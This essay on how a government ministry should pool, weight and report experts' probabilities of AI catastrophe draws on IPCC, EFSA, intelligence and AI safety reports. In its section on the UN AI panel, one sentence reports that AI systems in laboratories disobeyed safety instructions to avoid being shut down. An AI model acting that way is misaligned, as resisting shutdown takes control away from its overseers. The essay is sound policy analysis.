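I think the ministry should leave J out of the calculation and report J's refusal beside the result, for example as "nine of ten experts; one declined every form of the question". If the ministry instead reported a mean of "up to 18.5%", nine of those percentage points would come from J's silence. The calculation that includes J belongs in an appendix, for readers who want to know how much one missing answer could change the result.

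### Disagreement, imprecision and silence

A panel range can be wide because the experts disagree or because each expert is uncertain, and readers can't tell which from its two ends. If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, the covering range is 1–30%. It is also 1–30% if both experts give that range, but then they have no disagreement to debate.

Averages have the opposite fault of hiding disagreement. The estimates from A to F differ 200-fold, but the range for the mean would be the same if all six had said 6.27%. With J included, that range is 14.6 percentage points wide. J's silence accounts for 10 of these points, G's imprecision for 2.9, I's for 1.2 and H's for 0.5.

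It takes only a few lines to report the sources of width separately:

| Source | What the ministry can report |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Six experts gave single numbers, from 0.1% to 20%, with a median of 3.5% |
| Individual imprecision | Three gave no single number; their ranges are 1–30%, 0.01–5% and 0.1–12.5%, the last worked out from comparisons |
| Missing answers | One expert declined every form of the question |

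People who give ranges can disagree too. F's 20% is outside H's range, so F and H disagree wherever in that range H might settle. G and H may agree, because both answers allow anything from 1% to 5%. The ministry can find the real conflicts by checking which answers don't overlap.

It can also count the experts on each side of a threshold, which requires no averaging. Five experts (C to G) put the risk at or above 1%, two (A and B) put it below 1%, H and I have ranges that span 1%, and J's position is unknown. For the decision about the regulation, I would rather have this count than any of the pooled ranges.

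### Pooling into a set instead of a number

The mean of A's 0.1% and F's 20% is about 10%, which neither of them believes. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, following Levi, say that such a figure can be a bargain or a compromise but isn't common ground. On their view, people who want to investigate something together should start by ruling out only what they all rule out, so a group should start with the covering range and narrow it as evidence comes in.

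It also keeps some attractive properties that no average has together. One concerns the order in which people pool and learn. Suppose A and F come across evidence that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The ministry could pool their opinions and then update the result, or let each of them update and then pool:

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
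| Mean | 50% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12% | 12% |
| Smallest range covering both | 0.9–69% | 0.9–69% |

A pooling rule is called externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after updating. The mean is not externally Bayesian. Rules that multiply probabilities are, but they can change a probability that the forecasters agree on when a question has more than two answers. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025) gives the example of two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50%. When the analyst splits rain into light and heavy and pools all three outcomes by multiplying, the chance of no rain comes out at 52%. No rule that produces a single probability always avoids both problems, but the covering range does. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* extends the result about order to some other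 ways of updating.

But perhaps the order of averaging and updating should matter. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, imagines that Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and 10% of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it's mild and Bob remains certain that it's severe. Averaging these new opinions gives 50% for each, while averaging the original opinions and then updating gives 9% for mild and 91% for severe. The second result seems better, because Alice gave only a 10% chance to something that happened and so has lost some credibility. The same effect explains the mean's 50% in the table, since F expected the evidence more than A did. In this respect, the mean's failure looks to me more like a virtue.

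Elkin and Pettigrew describe another property in terms of bets. Suppose A and F run a fund, and give the same 0.1% and 20% to a smaller AI disaster that they would both survive. A ticket pays $100 if the disaster happens. If the fund uses their mean, it will pay up to about $10 for the ticket, which A thinks is worth 10 cents. Walley interpreted a lower probability as the highest price at which someone would buy such a bet, and an upper probability as the lowest price at which they would sell it. A fund that used the covering range would buy for at most 10 cents and sell for at least $20, so neither partner would expect a trade to lose money. But the fund would hardly ever trade, and a ministry that acted only when every expert approved would similarly hardly ever act.

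The covering range, or convex hull, loses the experts' agreement that two events are unconnected, which they may care about. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance to a big cyberattack and 10% to a laboratory leak, another gives 50% to each, and both think the two events are unconnected. The first expert then puts the chance of both happening at 1%, and the second at 25%. The averages are 30% for each event and 13% for both, but two unconnected events with a 30% chance each would coincide only 9% of the time. The averages therefore imply a connection that neither expert believes in, and the convex hull includes all such averages. Elkin and Pettigrew's remedy is to keep only the experts' own probabilities and leave out the averages between them, which satisfies every condition on their list. In practice, that means publishing every expert's answers.

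Nau's more basic objection is that a covering range can only grow as more experts join, and reflects only the least informative of them. Using the overlap between ranges instead is no better. G, H and I overlap at 1–5%, which looks precise, but adding A's 0.1% leaves no overlap. Nau thinks a larger panel should at least be able to give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that someone looking for common ground among more people should expect to find less of it. Both positions are reasonable, because the two sides want different things from a pool. A minister who hires experts to learn from them will probably side with Nau.

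In Nau's own method, experts say how much they would stake on their judgments. Each has a fixed sum to bet with and can name several ranges, risking more of the sum on wide ranges and less on narrow ones. G might risk everything on 1–30% but only a third on 3–15%. The analyst then averages the experts' judgments, weighted by their stakes. The result preserves unanimity and is the same whether the analyst pools or updates first. When experts contradict each other, an opponent can bet against all of them and be sure of a profit, which serves as a measure of their conflict. In one of Nau's illustrations, one expert sets an upper limit of 40% and another a lower limit of 50%, and the opponent can guarantee a profit of 5% of the total stake. Nau recommends the method for small groups judging a few ambiguous events, which describes the ministry's panel well, but G's stakes on extinction would have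 to be hypothetical.

### Whose opinion should count for more

The methods so far either give the experts equal weights or allow any weights at all. Equal weights have been good enough for serious work, such as a study of reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that Stewart and Ojea Quintana mention. But they are hard to defend if one expert is clearly better informed, and several people have proposed ways to identify that expert.

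The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before the real questions, experts answer test questions about quantities in their field that the analyst knows and they don't. For each quantity they give a low value, a middle value and a high value, chosen so that they think there is a 5% chance of the truth being below the low one and a 5% chance of its being above the high one. The analyst then calculates two scores:

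- **Calibration** is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.
- **Information** is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of these scores, and anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff gets no weight. The calibration score falls steeply as more answers land outside an expert's ranges. Out of 20 test questions, a good expert should have about two such answers. With six, evenly split between too high and too low, the score is about 0.1. With ten, it is about 0.0001, and the expert has almost no influence on the panel result.

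The ministry may find that refusers also refuse the test. Expert G might take it, but Expert I, who offers only comparisons, probably wouldn't, and Expert J certainly wouldn't. An expert with no score gets no weight, so the method would drop refusers for not having numbers, just as the official with the "expert estimate" box did. The test questions would also have to be about things that have already happened, such as how fast models improved last year. Carvalho and Larson (2012) warn in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* that success with past predictions doesn't necessarily carry over to future ones, and questions about last year's models are extremely far removed from questions about the end of civilisation.

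Carvalho and Larson prefer to calculate weights from the experts' answers. Their method behaves as if the experts kept revising their opinions, giving more weight to colleagues whose answers were close to their own, until everybody agreed. Three experts who say 90%, 5% and 20% have a mean of 38%, but the method gives 32%, because the one who says 90% is far from the others. The method needs no test, but it gives less weight to whoever is in the minority. Even if nobody had learned anything about AI, it would push the result down on a panel made up mostly of sceptics and up on a panel of worried people.

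An expert's other beliefs can be a better clue to their reliability. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992) describe a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two political scientists for the probability of each combination of state and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor's answers take the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, the man should ignore that professor about New Jersey too. He would not have found this out if he had asked only about the state. The ministry can make a similar check by reading the experts' reasons before it chooses any weights.

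A single weight for each expert may also not be enough. *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2026) gives an example with two events, one in the labour market and one in the property market. Laura gives the labour event 90% and the property event 10%, and Ray gives the reverse. Each happens to put the chance of both events at 9%, so any average of those two answers is also 9%. But if Laura knows only about labour and Ray only about property, we should believe each of them about their own subject, which makes the chance of both about 81%. Hill proposes letting experts say how confident they are in each belief, and using that information to pool their beliefs.

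AI panels could easily make this mistake. A computer scientist might be sure that somebody will build superintelligent AI but know little about how governments would respond, while an expert on governments might understand their likely response but know little about whether anyone will build it. If both answer 5%, their agreement shouldn't reassure the ministry until it has seen how each expert reached that number.

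### Representing the experts without averaging them

Averaging experts' estimates caused problems for American nuclear regulators. In the 1980s, two big studies estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the electricity industry's research institute. Their results for the same sites differed widely, partly because one expert's model of ground shaking pulled Livermore's mean far upwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which in 1997 published a procedure for using experts.

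In the SSHAC procedure, resource experts present data and proponent experts argue for particular models. A separate team of integrators questions them in workshops, decides which models are defensible, and gives each one a weight. Reviewers follow the work from the start and can object while there is still time to change it. The 1997 report defined the integrators' task as representing the centre, body and range of the views that the wider technical community would hold if it had done the study. The commission's 2012 guidance changed this to the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, so integrators now have to judge whether a view can be defended instead of guessing how many people would hold it.

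This suits experts who refuse to give probabilities much better than a vote. I could explain why a catastrophe seems more likely than ten heads in a row, and someone like Narayanan, who thinks no method justifies a number, could argue that in a workshop. Neither would have to supply a percentage, because the integrators are responsible for the weights. It also stops the ministry from counting an argument twice. If D and E both rely on the same forecast of computing power, an integrator can treat them as one argument with two supporters, whereas an average would count them as two opinions.

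The ministry would still be relying on judgement, though, now that of a few integrators. Integrators in seismology can compare a model with thousands of recorded earthquakes, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and people disagree about which arguments are respectable. Integrators who found the idea of an AI takeover silly could rule out F's view as indefensible, and integrators from the AI safety community could do the same to A's. The ministry would need to choose integrators from both camps and publish the reasons for any exclusion. A full study also takes years, which may be too long if the experts who expect a catastrophe this decade are right.

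### Experts who try to sway the result

An expert who knows how the ministry will combine the answers may be tempted to adjust hers. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a covering range is especially easy to manipulate, because one extremist can stretch it to something like 1–99%. Suppose G privately believes 1–30% but wants the panel to look clueless, and reports 0.0001–60% instead. With J left out, the results change like this:

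| Rule | G reports 1–30% | G reports 0.0001–60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.3–9.5% | 4.2–12.8% |
| Median | 1–5% | 0.5–5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8–4.1% | 0.3–4.7% |
| Smallest range covering everyone | 0.01–30% | 0.0001–60% |

The median is fairly stable at the upper end, but G still moves the lower end across the ministry's 1% threshold.

Experts can also refuse as a tactic, and how well this works depends on how the ministry treats refusals. If it drops them, an expert with strong views usually moves the mean away from her own view by refusing. Had F refused in the first round, the mean of the remaining five would have been 3.5% instead of 6.3%, and had A refused it would have been 7.5%. But if the ministry enters every refusal as 0–100% and then prepares for the worst case, a worried expert can have more influence by refusing than by giving any honest number, because her refusal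 is treated as 100%. A sceptic could exploit a ministry that acted only on the lower end in the same way. This is another reason to keep J out of the headline figure.

Some pressures on experts have nothing to do with the policy. Carvalho and Larson cite earlier work suggesting that forecasters with a reputation to protect stay close to the likely consensus, while those trying to build one exaggerate whatever they expect the consensus to understate. Anonymous answers reduce both temptations. Nau adds that even an honest person may widen a range for strategic reasons. If you offer to bet at any odds between two limits, the people who accept may know more than you do, so leaving a margin is sensible. An expert who expects hostile questions from a parliamentary committee could reasonably leave one too.

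Nobody can tell from a wide range whether an expert is being strategic, cautious or truthful. But the ministry can ask for reasons, and an expert who has stretched a range from 30% to 60% must then give an argument for 60% that colleagues will read. The ministry can also recalculate the panel result, leaving out each expert in turn. If leaving out one expert would change the decision, the minister should hear that expert's argument before acting on the result.

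## How advisory bodies report judgements without numbers

The ministry has to summarise the panel's answers for a minister who may spend only five minutes on them. A percentage fits easily into a summary, but officials tend to reduce a refusal, or a range with reasons, to a word such as "unlikely" or "uncertain". Climate scientists, food regulators and intelligence analysts have spent decades trying to give such words definite meanings, and others can learn from how readers have misunderstood them.

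### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. Its authors report how probable an outcome is on one scale, called likelihood, and how far they trust a finding on another, called confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven likelihood terms:

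| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages attached. Authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Confidence can differ from likelihood. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can have very high confidence that the next toss is about as likely as not to land heads.

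The scales were easier to confuse in the IPCC's 2007 report, where "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. Different groups of authors also used them differently. According to IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), Working Group I, which covers the physical science, mostly used likelihood, while Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, used both. Mastrandrea and colleagues, who included Elmar Kriegler of the tipping-points survey, wanted everyone to follow the same rules. They also told authors what to report when they know more or less about something:

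| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or nobody can measure them | The quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement, with no confidence level |
| Only the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | A confidence level if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
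| A probability for an event | The likelihood, provided that confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or some of its percentiles, on the same condition |

An expert who refuses to give a probability would find little to object to in the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues. On a question like AI catastrophe, report writers could put "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the outcome depends on, without giving a probability. The guidance also forbids them to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. An analyst who enters 50% wherever a probability is missing makes the same mistake.

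The same rules could deprive the minister of useful information, though. Authors who follow them strictly might leave out the numbers A to F gave, because hardly anyone has high confidence in a probability of AI catastrophe. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly guard against this by encouraging authors to report on improbable but very harmful outcomes, with figures where possible.

The terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both A's 0.1% and one in a billion, and "very unlikely" includes probabilities above and below the 1% break-even probability. A numerical range avoids this problem, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer one when authors have enough information to give it.

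### What readers take the words to mean

David Budescu and two colleagues tested the IPCC's terms in "Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" (2009). They gave 223 people sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. People's answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Some participants could consult the IPCC's conversion table, but their answers were still too close to 50%. Printing the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the IPCC's intended meanings.

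Budescu and others repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, and reported in 2014 that people made the same error and that adding numbers again reduced it. Mandel and Irwin later found that numbers alone work as well as numbers with words, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the numbers.

A minister who makes this error will overestimate a danger that the experts call "very unlikely" and underestimate one they call "very likely". If most of a panel's answers are below 10%, reporting them in words would therefore tend to make the risk sound bigger than the experts meant. But Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also adjust their interpretation according to how serious the consequences seem, so "unlikely" may mean something different to a reader when it describes human extinction than when it describes a wet summer.

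O'Reilly notes in *Uncertainty* that the IPCC's leaders intend calibrated wording to make reports scientifically clearer, but that the stylised language makes them harder to read.

These scales also create a difficulty for experts who refuse to give probabilities. Suppose expert J tells an official informally that a catastrophe seems "unlikely", and the official puts this into a report that uses the IPCC's scale. Readers will take J to mean that the probability is between 0% and 33%. If J meant only "I don't expect it", the official should quote the word as J's own, not as a term from the scale.

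### Forty scenarios with no probabilities

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) described 40 ways global greenhouse gas emissions might develop by 2100 if governments adopted no new climate policies. The team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, sorted these scenarios into four families (A1, A2, B1 and B2) with different assumptions about population, trade and technology. They called all 40 equally sound and declined to give any of them a probability. The next year, the IPCC combined the scenarios with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

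The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who had co-written the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to the experts' refusal to say how likely 5.8°C of warming was. He argued that a government would react very differently if 5.8°C were a remote possibility than if it were as likely as 3°C. Without probabilities from the experts, he said, readers would supply their own, and most readers knew much less about the subject.

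The obvious probabilities for a reader to supply are equal ones. But the team had also picked out six scenarios as illustrations, three of them from family A1, so "equal" could mean at least three things:

| Family | Families equally likely | Six illustrative scenarios equally likely | All 40 scenarios equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 25% | 50% | 42.5% |
| A2 | 25% | 17% | 15% |
| B1 | 25% | 17% | 22.5% |
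| B2 | 25% | 17% | 20% |

A reader who counted scenarios would conclude that A1 was two or three times as likely as B2 just because of how the team had divided them, though nobody on the team had claimed either ratio.

Schneider's prediction came true within months. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming by 2100 would be between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. They stated their assumption, but a newspaper reader who saw only the result could easily have thought that the IPCC's experts had judged the scenarios equally likely.

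Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied to Schneider that scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, and that nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. They thought researchers should study all possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar argument about AI. Emissions also depend on what governments decide, so a probability for each scenario would partly be a forecast of how governments would react to the report.

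Both sides had a point, and the IPCC has since done part of what Schneider wanted. Its 2021 report gives a range of warming for each of five emissions scenarios (3.3–5.7°C by the end of the century in the highest, for instance) and the likelihood of that range if the scenario happens. The IPCC still doesn't say how likely the scenarios are, and readers have continued to make their own assumptions. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that people kept describing an earlier high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

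A ministry that publishes scenarios for AI should expect the same. If its experts refuse to give probabilities, it can at least ask them to rank the scenarios by likelihood or name any that seem far-fetched. It should also warn readers that the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is.

### The sea-level range that left out the ice

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently begun to flow faster into the sea, and the models of the time couldn't reproduce this. The report therefore assumed that the ice would keep flowing at its 1993–2003 rate, and noted above the column of figures that they excluded future rapid changes in ice flow.

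They also explained the omission in the text. If the faster flow increased in step with temperature, the upper figures would rise by another 10–20 centimetres. They said they couldn't exclude larger values and understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

Many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper bound anyway. Because the IPCC's 2001 report had given 9–88 centimetres, some journalists reported that scientists had become less worried about sea-level rise. In fact, those scientists had become more worried about the ice and had left it out. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues complained in *Science* that year that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus fixed the expected numbers in policymakers' minds and drew attention away from the possibilities that experts couldn't agree on.

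Every statement was honest and correct, but 59 is easier to copy into a planning document than a paragraph on ice dynamics. A ministry that reports "4.3–9.5%" for its panel and explains in a footnote what J did likewise risks having readers copy the range without the explanation.

The 2021 report projected a likely sea level rise of 63–101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, counting only processes in which there was at least medium confidence. It also gave figures for what this range left out, stating that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. The main sea level chart shows this possibility as a dashed line above the likely range, so anyone who copies the chart also copies the warning.

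An engineer designing a nuclear power station on the coast can use the dashed line to check whether the site would survive 2 metres of sea-level rise, but not to work out how likely that rise is. The possibility is described as "low-likelihood", which is a judgement about probability, but no figure is given.

This solution works less well for AI. With sea level, the experts didn't know how bad things could get, so "2 metres" gave people new information. With AI, everybody already knows that the worst outcome is that everyone dies, and most of the argument is about how likely that is. The method could still help with timing or with smaller disasters. For example, experts could name the earliest date at which they couldn't rule out an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control.

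### EFSA's conditional conclusions

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on whether foods, pesticides and additives are safe. In its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, EFSA asks its experts to list everything that makes them uncertain and to express the combined effect as a probability or a range of probabilities. They may use judgement where they have no data, and they may give an answer such as "more than 90%". If they can't include a source of uncertainty in that probability, even roughly, they must describe it, state what they assumed about it, and make the conclusion conditional on that assumption.

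Suppose EFSA's experts are 95% sure that a pesticide is safe, assuming that an untested chemical it breaks down into is harmless. If they were 90% sure of the assumption, the overall probability that the pesticide is safe would be at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. It would be at most 95.5%, because the pesticide might still be safe in the other 10% of cases. If nobody will give a probability for the assumption, the overall figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. The 95% is still useful, because officials can see from it that they should get the chemical tested before worrying about anything else.

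EFSA also has a scale of verbal terms, adapted from the IPCC's but with categories that don't overlap. "Unlikely" means 10–33%, for example, so it excludes anything that EFSA would call "very unlikely". The scale also has an entry for experts who can't give any probability. They should report the answer as "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown", and they shouldn't hint at a probability with a word like "negligible" when they discuss the uncertainties they couldn't quantify. An expert who refuses to give probabilities but thinks the risk is small must therefore either express that view in numbers, however rough, or leave it out.

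The insistence on conditions is the most useful part for the ministry. G thinks a catastrophe can happen only if somebody builds superintelligent AI within the period, so G could truthfully say that there will be no catastrophe if nobody does. If a headline left out the condition, that statement would sound very reassuring. EFSA keeps the assumption attached to the conclusion, and Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly suggest judging separately how certain the cause is and how certain the effect would be. An expert who won't say how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI may still say how likely a catastrophe would be if they did.

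A conditional conclusion can also avoid the question. An expert who says that AI is safe "assuming that companies can control it" has assumed the answer to nearly everything the minister wanted to know. The ministry should check whether anyone could test the assumption, as they could with the chemical.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence

American intelligence agencies also try to separate likelihood from confidence. *Analytic Standards*, a 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, gives percentages for seven verbal terms. They differ from the IPCC's and EFSA's, so an official who reads all three kinds of report has to remember which organisation she is reading:

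| Term | IPCC | EFSA | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |

C's 2% would be "very unlikely" to the IPCC, "extremely unlikely" to EFSA, and "almost no chance" to an American intelligence analyst.

US Intelligence Community Directive 203 forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In January 2025 the CIA said that it judged "with low confidence" that Covid-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. "Low confidence" meant that the evidence was weak, but a hurried reader might conclude that the CIA thought a research origin unlikely.

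"Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability" (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) explains what confidence is for. In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama found the discussion confusing.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that if Obama had to decide that day, he could combine all the estimates of whether bin Laden was in the house into one probability and act on it. Confidence mattered for deciding whether to wait. If another month of watching the house would probably have pushed the estimate close to 0% or 100%, waiting might have been worth the risk that bin Laden would leave. They therefore think a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far the probability could move as new information arrives.

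A 2018 study divided confidence into how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's opinions differ, and how much new information could change the answer. An expert can report all three without giving a probability. For example, an expert might say that the evidence is poor, that sensible colleagues' estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, and that a year of testing more capable models could change the expert's mind completely. That would give a minister a reason to pay for the tests, which "low confidence" alone would not.

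Joyce and Levi would deny that people can always reduce a range to a single number, but they could accept everything Friedman and Zeckhauser say about confidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), may be the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The contributors disagree about whether anyone should give probabilities at all. The senior advisers included Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Russell, who wouldn't give a percentage in court. Narayanan, who thinks such figures are too unreliable for policy, was also a senior adviser, and Kapoor was one of the writers.

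Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement about losing control of AI entirely in words. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". Some in the second group think that AI could cause human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different expectations about three things:

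- what future AI systems will be able to do
- whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes
- where people will deploy them, and with what access and permissions

An official can use this to decide what to ask the experts next. She can also learn that the authors judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for such a disaster. The cutoff matters because the field changes a lot in a year.

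She can't tell how many experts are on each side, or how worried the worried ones are. "Some experts" might be three people or half the field. If a disaster would be bad enough, a 0.1% chance of it merits attention, and so does a 50% chance. All six panel members who gave numbers, from A's 0.1% to F's 20%, could therefore belong to the group that thinks the risk merits attention. Surveys of experts contain rough answers to both questions, but Bengio and colleagues don't quote any in their discussion of loss of control. They do list the lack of "uncertainty estimation" as a gap in the evidence.

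They do publish numerical forecasts on other questions. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they report that experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018–2024 into two years. Experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, by 2030. The best published score on the test's first three tiers had already reached 88% by the spring of 2026, so the experts probably underestimated AI badly. Readers can see this because the experts gave a number and a date, whereas no later event could disprove the statement that "some experts consider such scenarios implausible".

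Bengio and colleagues also present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They say experts have little consensus about which is most likely. Schneider's objection applies here too, because a reader who sees four scenarios may well assign each a 25% probability.

The introduction doesn't define words such as "likely" or "plausible" with percentages, so readers shouldn't assume they have the meanings given in the IPCC's scale. According to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any particular contributor, so officials shouldn't treat it as an agreed position. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes the previous edition as the best available summary of evidence on AI policy, but argues that there was no established process for forming a scientific consensus. IPCC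 authors debate, without voting, until they reach an agreement they can justify, and use the calibrated terms when they can't agree. Bommasani, who also helped write the 2026 edition, wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to try something similar.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

Since then, the United Nations has created a scientific panel for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, and its job includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree. Its preliminary report appeared in July 2026, and UN (2026) expects the first full one in 2027. The IPCC works much more slowly. Experts reviewed the first draft of its next volume on the physical science from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), and this was the first of several reviews. AI could change a great deal during a process that long.

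The UN panel doesn't use a scale for likelihood or confidence. It writes that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. From the second statement, officials can learn that the risk is rising, but not whether it is going from one in a million to one in a thousand or from 5% to 20%. Under the IPCC's rules, authors who knew only the direction of a change would also state their confidence in it, or at least the quality of the evidence.

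Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This suggests he thinks nobody has proved AI safe, but like Ibrahim's "It's not zero", it is compatible with any probability of catastrophe above zero. Scientists couldn't give such a guarantee for many other technologies either. The statement carries more weight alongside the panel's evidence that AI systems in laboratories have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

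The panel gives many numbers on economics. It cites a group of forecasters, including economists and AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI improves rapidly. It reports that most of their disagreement was about what would happen within each scenario rather than how fast AI would advance, and that forecasts of AI's overall economic effect differ by a factor of ten. Since the panel gives numbers here despite expert disagreement, a minister might reasonably ask why it gives none for catastrophe.

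The panel's examples of areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" include AI's effects on jobs, its use of energy and water, and how much it would help terrorists make biological weapons. Loss of control isn't on the list, but since the list only gives examples, this doesn't mean the panel is confident about that risk. The panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, it doesn't mention the experts who think loss of control is implausible, but that doesn't mean those experts had changed their minds by July.

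All 40 members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings, and the disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point. A reader therefore can't attribute any particular sentence about catastrophe to all of them.

She also shouldn't count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir contributed to both reports, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its claims about risk. The ministry has the same problem when D and E rely on the same forecast of computing power.

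### The EU's code of practice

EU law requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess the models' risks, and the companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show how they are complying. The code calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of each serious risk, but these estimates can be purely verbal. Companies can give them as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in any other adequate format. The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

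A company whose experts refuse to give probabilities can still comply with the code by using words such as "unlikely". That seems reasonable, because if the code accepted only numbers, companies would report them whether or not anyone believed them. But the code doesn't say what percentage "unlikely" stands for. It could mean 5% at one company and 40% at another, and a regulator comparing their tables couldn't see the difference.

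The code also requires the companies to use at least "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these and that there is no consensus on what they are. They describe one candidate that might suit experts who refuse to give probabilities, an adaptation of the methods used for nuclear power stations. Assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, then place the risk in a band instead of giving a point probability, and write down their assumptions.

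Companies must also decide which risks are acceptable, and the code bases this decision mainly on what a model can do. A company sets capability tiers in advance, such as being able to substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and then tests which tier its model has reached. The company may consider probabilities, but it can define the tiers without them. This gives regulators something to check, which a word like "moderate" doesn't. The tiers don't specify how likely a disaster is once a model reaches them, so whoever chose them has made a judgement about probability without having to state it.

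If a company reports only "moderate", a regulator can infer that somebody there made a judgement, and she can ask how. She can't compare the label with another company's "moderate" or multiply it by a cost. If the European Commission asked each company to print the percentage range it had in mind beside every verbal label, or to state that it had none, she could at least tell which companies had estimated a probability and which had refused.

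## Cost-benefit analysis when the probability is a range

The minister has to decide whether the panel's answers justify spending money. The regulation described earlier, with its break-even probability of 1%, was certain to prevent the catastrophe. If a policy only makes a catastrophe less likely, the calculation also has to include how much of the risk it removes.

### The break-even probability

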